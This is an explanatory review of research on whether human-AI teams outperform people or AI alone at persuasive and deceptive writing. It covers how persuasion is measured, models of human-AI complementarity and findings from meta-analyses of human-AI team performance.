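# Do human-AI teams outperform people or AI alone at persuasive and deceptive writing?

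## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write political messages, advertisements, sales pitches and fraudulent emails. Someone who wants to persuade or deceive people in writing can therefore write the text alone, have a model write it, or work on it with a model. It matters to marketing departments, and for safety, whether the collaboration works better than either alone. AI developers and government institutes test how much harm people could do with models, and whoever designs such a test has to decide whether a person, a model or both should write the text.

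A developer who measures only the text a model produces by itself will underestimate the danger if a professional propagandist working with the model would write something much more persuasive. Measuring what volunteers write with the model will also underestimate the danger if they mostly make good drafts worse, because a real offender could send the model's draft unchanged. Which error is bigger depends on how much people improve or worsen the model's writing, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a newspaper article, a live chat and a scam email.

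### Three conditions and two comparisons

"Human alone" means that a person writes without AI help but with any other tools they would normally use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, insist on allowing those other tools. Without a search engine, for example, the person looks weaker than they are, which makes the AI's contribution look larger. "AI alone" means that a model writes the text from a standard instruction. A person wrote that instruction, but nobody adapts it to the case, chooses among the outputs or edits the text. "Team" means that a person and a model both shape the text, regardless of which makes the final decision.

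These three conditions allow two different comparisons, where H, A and T are the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the team does better than the human alone (T > H), and synergy when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone (T > max(H, A)). In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) split synergy into T > H and T > A, and call the second "AI augmentation". Their scores are probabilities of being correct, because they consider decisions with a right answer, such as medical diagnoses. Persuasion has no right answer, so its scores must come from some measure of effect on readers.

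The invented scores below show how the two comparisons can give different results. Each score is the number of points a message moves the average reader towards the writer's view, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writer | Human alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI ÷ human alone | Person with AI ÷ better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who rewrites the model's draft | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
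| Novice who sends the draft unchanged | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expert who rewrites the model's draft | 10 | 8 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first novice achieves augmentation without synergy, improving from 4 to 6 with the model when its untouched draft would have scored 8. An experiment without an AI-alone condition would show the 50 per cent gain but not the loss relative to that draft. The expert achieves both augmentation and synergy. Whenever the person writes better than the model, any augmentation is also synergy, so the distinction matters only when the model is the better writer. The table also shows both testing errors. A test of the model alone would give 8 and miss the expert's 12, and a test on the first novice would give 6 and miss the 8 that the untouched draft would have scored.

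The two ratios come from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, where Vaccaro and colleagues call the first the harmful capability uplift ratio and the second the synergy ratio. Uplift here means how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, but the word has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists organisations that use it for any gain in human performance, for help to bad actors in particular, or for the difference between successive model versions. It also notes that "uplift" suggests an improvement, although the measured effect of giving people AI can be zero or negative.

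In the table, the novice who contributes nothing, and so is not really part of a team, has the largest uplift. High uplift is therefore not evidence of good teamwork, since it may only mean that a weak writer used a strong model.

The ratio can also become very large when the person alone scores close to zero. For a task like making a pathogen, it is alarming if AI help enables someone who couldn't do it before, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign in itself. But messages often persuade nobody, and a writer whose message goes from no effect to half a point with AI help is still not very persuasive. For persuasion, differences in points are usually a safer measure.

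Augmentation is the useful comparison when law, ethics or safety requires that a person stay involved, because it shows whether AI helps that person. A scammer doesn't have to keep a person involved and can use whichever option works best, so for misuse the useful comparison is synergy, which shows whether the person adds anything. Experimenters tend to leave this comparison out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, across all kinds of tasks, and for only 171 of them had the experimenters also measured the AI alone.

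### What a team can look like

A person's smallest contribution is to write the prompt, the instruction given to the model. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, count it as "human–machine teaming" when a fluent English speaker improves the instruction and sample articles given to the model, even if nobody edits the output. They also had a person read the finished articles and discard those that failed to make the intended point. Choosing among outputs without rewriting them is called curation. How much it can help depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the curator can tell which one will work.

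Human-AI teams can also work by editing, with either party revising the other's draft. *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) describes both arrangements. In one, ChatGPT wrote the first draft of an advertisement or campaign message, and a professional from a consulting firm edited it, or merely took ideas from it, and made the final decision. In the other, the professional wrote the first draft and ChatGPT worked on that. The second arrangement is still a team because both parties shape the text, though it sounds less like a person using a tool.

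A person can also supervise a system that runs mostly by itself. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) is about fiction, not persuasion, but its design shows how small the human role can be. Each story went through six steps (a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision). In each mixed condition, people filled only one kind of role, such as reviewer, and AI agents did the rest. Someone who runs a network of fake accounts might likewise only review messages. If they check one in a thousand, the arrangement is AI alone for most practical purposes.

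Prompting takes a clear idea of what one wants, curation takes an understanding of the audience, and editing takes skill with words. A person may have only one of these abilities, so a team may lose either because the person had nothing to add or because the experiment didn't use the ability they had.

### Persuading and deceiving

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction. Under this definition, persuasion does not have to involve falsehood. A message that gives accurate figures on a vaccine's benefits is as much an attempt at persuasion as one that invents them.

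The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives nobody, so the "deceptive messages" in an experiment are, strictly speaking, messages meant to deceive, and they can fail. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and a fact-checker who went through such a message line by line would find no false statement.

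Researchers disagree about how deception relates to persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on language models, treats deception as a kind of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. It distinguishes both from rational persuasion, which leaves people understanding how and why their beliefs changed. Other authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. It is also unclear whether a model can intend anything, but in the AI-alone condition a person wrote the instruction, so we can treat the intention as theirs.

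When comparing teams, the skills that persuasion and deception require matter more than how the two are classified. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, identifies two abilities needed for deception but not for persuasion as such: working out what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. A model might argue superbly and be poor at either. A person who adds nothing to a model's honest argument could still add a good deal to a lie, for instance by knowing which claims would sound odd to its readers. Evidence about honest political messages can therefore be applied to scams only with some caution.

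### What the experiments count as success

Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes, which are changes in what people believe, feel, intend or do, from proxies, which may accompany persuasion but do not prove that it occurred. The most common proxy is rated quality, where readers say how convincing a message is or which of two messages is better. Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, but a reader can admire an argument without being persuaded by it. Even if the readers who give the highest ratings also change their minds most, it does not follow that the message with the higher average rating changes more minds, because a pattern across readers need not hold across messages. This is a particular problem for research on teams, since polish is what an editor most reliably adds, and polish may please readers without persuading them.

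Attitude change is a more direct measure of persuasion. Typically one group reads a message, a control group does not, and both say how far they agree with its main claim. Goldstein and colleagues had each participant give an opinion on four topics without reading anything about them, which supplied the control data, and then read articles on two other topics. They measured agreement both as the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed and as an average score on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"), with "neither" at 50. A reader who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" scores 25 points higher on that scale but does not change the share who agree.

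Most experimenters measure attitudes right after participants read a message and never contact them again, so they cannot tell whether the effect lasts. They also pay people to read, whereas most people would scroll past the message on a social media feed. And people may change their opinion without changing how they vote. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) offers some reassurance on this last point. It used 317 studies to compare the effects of different versions of messages, and found that the versions' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Attitude change may therefore be a decent guide to whether the team's message works better than the model's, but a poor guide to how many people would act on either.

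Clicks record what people do, and they are the usual measure for online advertisements and for phishing messages, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. But a click count does not distinguish people who click out of curiosity and close the page from those who go on to buy the product or type in the password. The sender's name and the spam filter also affect the count, though neither has much to do with how well the message is written.

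Donations are harder to dismiss than ratings on an opinion scale because they cost the giver money. But the amounts are often small, and sometimes the money is what the researchers gave participants a few minutes earlier. Donations also vary a lot from person to person regardless of the message, so detecting a difference takes many participants. People may also donate because they feel awkward about refusing, so a donation is weak evidence of what they believe.

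Researchers often measure deception by how many false statements readers recognise as false. The test has to include true statements as well, because a reader who distrusts everything would identify every lie. Asking readers to look for lies also makes them more wary than they usually are in ordinary life, so the test probably understates how effective lies are. Detecting a lie is different from detecting that a machine wrote the text, since a reader may think a person wrote a model's message and still reject its claims.

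These scores are all per message or per conversation, so they don't measure throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader can deliver in a given time. A team that spends an hour on each message may score higher on every measure above and still reach far fewer people than a model that writes thousands of messages in that hour.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the experiments assign participants to conditions at random. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in outcome larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the condition. This works only if the conditions stay separate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about control groups that use AI without permission. Chatbots are now so widely available that participants in the "human alone" condition who write at home may be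 using one.

Researchers usually report effects in percentage points (pp). If 20 per cent of the control group agree with a claim and 30 per cent of those who read the persuasive text do, the effect is 10 pp, although the relative increase is 50 per cent. Researchers also use pp for attitude scales from 0 to 100, where a rise in the average from 45 to 50 is 5 pp.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95 per cent interval is calculated by a method that would produce intervals containing the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Suppose the team's messages move readers 1 pp further than the model's, with an interval from −1 to 3. The team may be clearly better, no better or slightly worse, so it would be a mistake to conclude either that the two are equal or that there is synergy.

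The benchmark for synergy is the score of whichever member, the person or the model, did better alone in the experiment. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is usually due partly to luck, so the benchmark tends to be a little too high and the team looks a little worse than it is. More data shrinks this bias.

The other problem is that these experiments sample writers as well as readers, and it is easy to forget about the writers. An experiment with ten thousand readers and five professional writers measures very precisely how persuasive those five people's texts are, but it gives a rather poor estimate for professionals in general.

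## Theory: how a team could beat both of its members

A team can do better than both of its members only if each contributes something the other lacks. In persuasive writing, this can happen in roughly three ways: the person and the model do different parts of the work, one chooses among the other's drafts, or they pool their judgement on questions that each sometimes gets wrong. Nearly all the formal theory concerns pooled judgement, where answers are right or wrong and the mathematics is manageable. Theorists mostly use "complementarity" to mean synergy itself, rather than the differences in skill that make it possible.

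### Dividing the work

Suppose a message's quality is the sum of two scores, one for understanding of the audience and one for prose. Suppose also that the person knows the audience better and the model writes better.

| Arrangement | Audience | Prose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| AI alone | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Team: person briefs, model writes | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Team: as above, then person rewrites the prose | 8 | 5 | 13 |

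Although the team in the last row combines an expert on the audience with an excellent writer, it scores the same as the person alone. Lighter editing does less damage. If the prose score falls in proportion to the share of the text that the person rewrites, the team scores above the model's 14 until the person has rewritten three-quarters of it.

Adding the scores is a simplification, but the team also wins under other rules. If quality is the product of the two scores, the person gets 40, the model 45 and the team 72. If a message is only as good as its weaker aspect, they get 5, 5 and 8. The team's advantage does require the person to get what they know about the audience onto the page. A local politician may sense that a phrase will grate without being able to put the reason into an instruction. If the person's instructions convey only 5 of their 8 points, the team's scores add up to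 14, the same as the model alone.

Some evidence from fiction suggests that it matters who does what. In *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI, and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, some students could only accept or reject the model's output. Others supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to the model, and a third group worked with it at every stage. Raters scored the accept-or-reject stories about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale than those of the other two groups, mainly because the stronger writers did worse that way. Students who supplied only the idea and outline did as well as those who worked on everything, as one would expect if they had mostly ideas to offer. But the experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show synergy, and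 ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model.

Few experimenters have tried a planned division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found three that assigned separate subtasks to the person and the model in advance. In most of the others, both did the whole task and the person made the final decision.

### Choosing among drafts

Someone who writes worse than the model can still help by picking its best draft. Take n drafts whose true effects on readers have a standard deviation of s points, meaning that they typically lie about that far from the average. Let r be the correlation between the selector's judgement and the true effects, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guesswork. Compared with a draft taken at random, the selector's favourite gains about

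r × s × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three drafts, 1.16 for five and about 2.5 for a hundred.

With five drafts, the selector's favourite is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in the selector's own ratings. Those ratings are only partly right, so the favourite's true effect is on average r times 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation equals s points. The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that effects and judgements both follow a bell curve, with a straight-line relationship between them. If a few drafts are disasters, it understates the value of a selector who can spot only disasters. The person who discarded off-point articles in Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment needed little more judgement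 than it takes to spot a disaster.

Realistic values of s are small. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 video advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviation of the true effects on vote choice was 1.5 pp in the 2018 races, 0.5 pp in the 2020 races below the presidential one, and 0.3 pp in the presidential race. With five drafts to choose from, the formula gives these gains in percentage points:

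| Spread of true effects (s) | r = 1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 pp | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 pp | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 pp | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

The average advertisement in those three sets moved vote choice by 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points, so a perfect selector would add a good deal, while a poor one would add almost nothing. These advertisements came from dozens of campaigns, and five drafts written by one model from one brief may well differ less from each other than the advertisements did.

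People seem to be poor judges of which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues and asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and long experience did not help. Of the professionals, 91 per cent said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

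Curators of raw model output may do somewhat better than this. Broockman and colleagues took their messages from sources like voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, so someone had presumably already removed the worst ones. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged mask-wearing. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners did better than laypeople, but every group expected larger effects than the messages had. Such overestimates don't matter for curators, who only have to rank the messages correctly.

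For the same reason, *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) is weaker evidence against expert judgement than its title suggests. One of its simple models predicted no effect for any of 53 schemes to get gym members to exercise more. Because that forecast is the same for every scheme, it can't be used to choose between them, so the model's success provides little information about r.

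A campaign can also test drafts instead of relying on judgement. If a survey experiment measures each draft's effect with a standard error of m, and the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of s, the correlation r between measured and true effects is s/√(s² + m²). With s and m both at 0.5 pp, r is 0.71 and choosing the best-scoring of five drafts gains 0.41 pp on average, compared with 0.06 pp for a selector with an r of 0.1. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budget on such tests. However, the survey results then determine which draft is used, and the person contributes only the decision to run the survey.

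When a person improves on the model's output by choosing among its drafts, the team shows synergy only if the chosen draft is also better than what the person would have written alone. If the model can rank its drafts as well as the person can, a better instruction could produce the same gain without the person.

### Combining judgements

Writers constantly have to judge things such as whether readers will believe a claim or take offence at a joke. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 per cent of these judgements right and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong 4 per cent of the time, and they disagree 32 per cent of the time. The team would be right 96 per cent of the time if it always sided with whichever member was right, but only 80 per cent if it settled disagreements by tossing a coin. If the two often make the same mistakes and are both wrong 15 per cent of the time,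 they disagree only 10 per cent of the time, and the team would reach just 85 per cent even if it settled every disagreement correctly.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how far such judgements overlap by having 145 people and several image-recognition networks classify the same distorted photographs. The correlation between the underlying confidence of a person and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. Even with this advantage, the mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. The study compared pairs with other pairs, not with the better member alone. It is unclear whether the low correlation would carry over to writing, since language models learn from human text and may have picked up human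 misjudgements from it.

Campagner and colleagues show when a team achieves synergy, meaning that it beats both of its members, if it always accepts an answer on which they agree. When the members disagree, the team must be right more than half the time both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the model. These two conditions are necessary and sufficient. If the model is more accurate than the person overall, synergy depends only on the cases where the team sides with the person.

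Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, look instead at how each member's errors vary across types of case. In their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in patients split evenly between two types. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The doctor's weight is their share of influence on the final grade.

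| Example | Patient type | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Doctor's weight | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Contrasting errors | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team relies on the doctor to the same extent in both examples, and the averages for doctor and algorithm are the same too. Synergy appears only where their strengths contrast more sharply. The general condition, when the algorithm is the better member, is

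(H − A) × average w < Cov(w, a − h)

Here H and A are average errors rather than scores, a and h are the errors on a particular kind of case, and w is the person's weight. The covariance on the right measures how reliably the team gives the person more weight where the algorithm is comparatively weak. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both examples. The right side is 0.10 when the errors are similar, which is less than the left side, and 0.175 when they contrast, which is more.

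Synergy is therefore impossible if the person always has the same weight, because the covariance is then zero. It is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. Misplaced trust can make the team worse than either member. With the similar errors above but weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so that the doctor has more influence only where the algorithm is better, the team's error is 0.79, higher than either member's.

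These impossibility results assume that, on any one kind of case, the team's error falls between its members' errors. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a text can contain the person's anecdote in the model's sentences and be better than anything either would have written alone. So the results apply to the choices that go into a text, but not necessarily to the whole text.

The team also has to know which member to trust, and no general rule can settle that. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two members' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate member, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This holds even when the probabilities are well calibrated, so that things given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent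 of the time. The result still allows for one member correcting only the other's obvious errors, roughly as an editor does when fixing the name of a town and leaving the rest alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that one reason synergy is hard to achieve in practice is uncertainty about how the two members' judgements relate.

Li and Steyvers show in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Suppose a person is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of question. If they always follow a model that is right 80 per cent of the time but equally confident in every answer, the team reaches 80 per cent. A second model is right only 75 per cent of the time. It is confident on half of the questions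 and always right on those, and it is right half the time on the rest. If the person follows this model only when it is confident and answers the other questions alone, the team reaches 87.5 per cent.

### How teams lose

The most direct way for a team to do worse than its better member is to override that member. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than both the clinicians and the team. In one of those four, on bleeding risk in endoscopy videos, the final diagnosis followed the clinician over the AI 1,059 times, and the clinician was right in only 410 of those cases.

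Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. But their own counts show that the clinicians stuck too closely to their own opinions rather than deferring too much, perhaps because they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Across the four studies, when the clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the final diagnosis was still wrong 66 per cent of the time. When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician gave way only 14 per cent of the time. Writers make the same mistake when they can't resist redoing a good AI draft.

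People also accept poor output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave some participants explanations of an AI's recommendations, hoping to help them spot its errors. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendations, right or wrong, so there was little net effect on accuracy. A fluent draft could well have a similar effect on an editor, because it looks like competent work.

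Anchoring on a first draft is harder to notice, because the result may be good. A person who starts from the model's draft tends to improve its sentences and keep its argument, so the team never considers alternatives, and n in the selection formula falls to one. Asking different people to work with the model may not restore much variety either. On Hosanagar and Ahn's measure of how alike the stories within a group were, unaided stories scored 0.65, stories for which students supplied the idea and outline scored 0.71, and accept-or-reject stories scored 0.78. A pool of similar drafts has a small s, so even an excellent selector gains little by choosing among them.

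Finally, the slower member can hold up the faster one. Students in Hosanagar and Ahn's study spent 69 per cent less time drafting with AI but more time editing, and their total time fell by only 36 per cent. Suppose that in an hour a model writes 100 individual messages that each move their reader 2 points, while a team writes 10 that each move their reader 3 points. The model produces 200 points of movement in total and the team 30. The extra time hardly matters for a single advertisement that a million people will see, but it matters a great deal in a live conversation, where the other party is waiting and throughput may decide the result.

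### When one member pulls ahead

As models improve, a person has to contribute more for the team to beat the model alone. In the division-of-labour example, if the model's grasp of the audience rises from 5 to 8.5, it scores 17.5 alone, while the best team still scores 17. In Donahue and colleagues' condition, a wider gap between H and A raises the left side, so the team has to place its trust more accurately.

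The more accurate a model is, the more selective a person must be in overriding it. If the model gets a share A of yes-or-no judgements right, and the person overrides a fraction p of its wrong answers and a fraction q of its right ones, the overrides raise accuracy only if p/q is greater than A/(1 − A). When the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the person must be more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 80 per cent the ratio must exceed 4, and at 95 per cent it must exceed 19. A person whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to hurting because the model improved.

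Being worse at a task may also make people worse at knowing when to defer to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this to explain why results differed between two tasks in one set of experiments. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people were right 82 per cent of the time, the AI 84 per cent and the team 89 per cent. Bansal and colleagues add that a much weaker partner can still be useful if its errors are independent, though synergy is then harder to observe.

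The gap matters less when the person has something the model couldn't supply even if it wrote or reasoned better. The usual example is private information. In Donahue and colleagues' example, a doctor has talked to the patient, while the algorithm has seen only the record. Similarly, a campaigner may know that a town is still angry about a closed hospital. But this kind of information is easy to pass on, and once the campaigner has added a sentence about it to the prompt, the model may need no further help.

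Access and relationships are harder to hand over to a model. A union official can speak at a members' meeting, and people read a message from a colleague differently from the same message sent by a stranger. These advantages don't depend on the quality of the text, so a person who writes much worse than the model can still make the team more persuasive. An experiment that shows every text to strangers under the same name removes both advantages, so it may miss synergy that would exist outside the experiment.

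## Meta-analyses of human-AI teams and of AI persuasion

Theory shows when a human-AI team could beat both of its members, but not how often real teams do. Researchers have tried to find out with meta-analyses, in which they average the results of many experiments and look for reasons the results differ. The large meta-analyses cover teams doing all kinds of tasks, and smaller ones compare AI persuaders with human persuaders. None covers people and AI writing persuasive messages together, so their averages are only indirect evidence about that case.

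### What Hedges' g measures

One experiment may score accuracy and another quality on a seven-point scale, so a meta-analyst first has to convert the results to a common unit. The usual choice is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples (about 0.98 with 20 people in each group). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

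If people with AI average 70 points, people without it average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 25, the same five-point difference gives a g of 0.2. A large g can therefore mean that AI helped a lot, or that participants' scores varied little to begin with.

More precise experiments get more weight in the average. The meta-analyses below also assume that the true effect varies between experiments, and they report I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from differences in the true effect rather than chance.

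### Teams at all kinds of tasks

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with enough statistical detail to calculate the effect size g. Of 5,126 papers, 74 contained qualifying experiments. These 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several arrangements or used several measures.

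| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Team against better member | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
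| Same, human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

The first three rows are consistent because a team can outscore both the person and the AI on average, yet score below the better of the two on each task. Suppose that on one task the person scores 5, the AI 10 and the team 8, and on another the person scores 10, the AI 5 and the team 9. The team averages 8.5 and the person and the AI each average 7.5, but the better member would have scored 10 each time. Teams did slightly better than AI alone on average, though the interval includes zero. MIT Sloan's announcement said that teams did not surpass AI working alone.

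Comparing a team with its better member also assumes that someone knows which member is better. A persuader often won't know, given how badly the professionals in Broockman and colleagues' study predicted which messages would work. A team that scores between its members can then be a reasonable hedge.

The largest contrast in the table is between tasks on which the AI alone outperformed the person alone and tasks on which the person did better. One likely reason is that the person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems. That pulls the team's score towards the person's, which hurts the team much more when the AI is the better member than when the person is.

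The effects also varied widely around the average. I² was 97.7 per cent, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If they follow a bell curve, around two-fifths of them are positive. The raw results are similar, with 140 of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy showing synergy, meaning that the team did better than its better member alone.

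The positive figure for creation tasks, which include writing, is uncertain because it rests on only 9 per cent of the effect sizes and its interval includes zero. The difference from decision tasks was statistically significant, however. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. Their supplementary results suggest a simpler explanation. Teams generally gained when the AI was weaker than the human, and the AI was usually weaker on creation tasks, where teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but the human alone by only 0.52. If that is the reason, the advantage of creation tasks should shrink as models become better writers.

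The three experiments with a planned division of labour averaged 0.22, with a very wide interval of −0.42 to 0.87. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's case and an AI then made the assessment. The team was right 93 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent and the therapists alone 75 per cent. In another, an AI predicted which images it would classify better than a person, classified those and left the rest to people. This team also did better than either the AI or people alone. In the third, people edited AI summaries of online posts, and editing an AI draft is probably the most familiar way of writing with AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

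### Objections to the 2024 result

The first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' study covered only 25 papers and included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Referees wanted a broader review and doubted that the experiments added much, so the team expanded the meta-analysis and dropped the experiments. These details come from *Peer Review Information*, the file of referees' reports and replies that Nature Human Behaviour published.

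One referee objected to using averages at all, arguing that in bail decisions or radiology, algorithms may be more accurate on average, but people stay involved to catch rare, disastrous errors. Vaccaro and colleagues replied that augmentation is the appropriate measure in such cases, and recommended that future measures account for how serious different errors are. I² and g can't settle this dispute, because an experiment that scores only average accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the worst mistakes do. The same problem arises in persuasion, where a propagandist might keep an editor who doesn't improve the average message but stops the one that would expose the operation.

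Another referee pointed out that if a strong AI only improves a weak person's performance, the same could be said of Google or Word. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues renamed that result from "weak synergy" to "augmentation".

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, that participants in these experiments had little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials without practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The clearest result was a synergy of −0.31 when participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback.

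None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. But the idea is plausible. If it is right, an advertiser who sees click rates every day has an advantage over someone who writes a single campaign speech, because the advertiser can learn when to overrule the model.

### Teams with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis provides little evidence about present models. Its search ended in June 2023, months after ChatGPT appeared, and most of the systems were built for classification or prediction. In 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the researchers simulated the AI. Results rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that there was no overall effect for 2022 and 2023. One might have expected the rise to continue with generative AI.

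Human-AI teams don't seem to have improved between the 2024 and 2026 analyses. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams beat the human alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that allowed the second comparison reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The 2024 and 2026 intervals overlap considerably, so the results aren't evidence that teams have become worse either.

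Few studies include an AI-alone condition, and researchers may be more likely to include one when they expect the AI to do well, which would exaggerate the typical loss. *AutoAnalysis* also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its results must come from outdated models. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. A second AI from another company agreed with 83 per cent of a sample of the agents' decisions about which papers to include, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for 30 papers.

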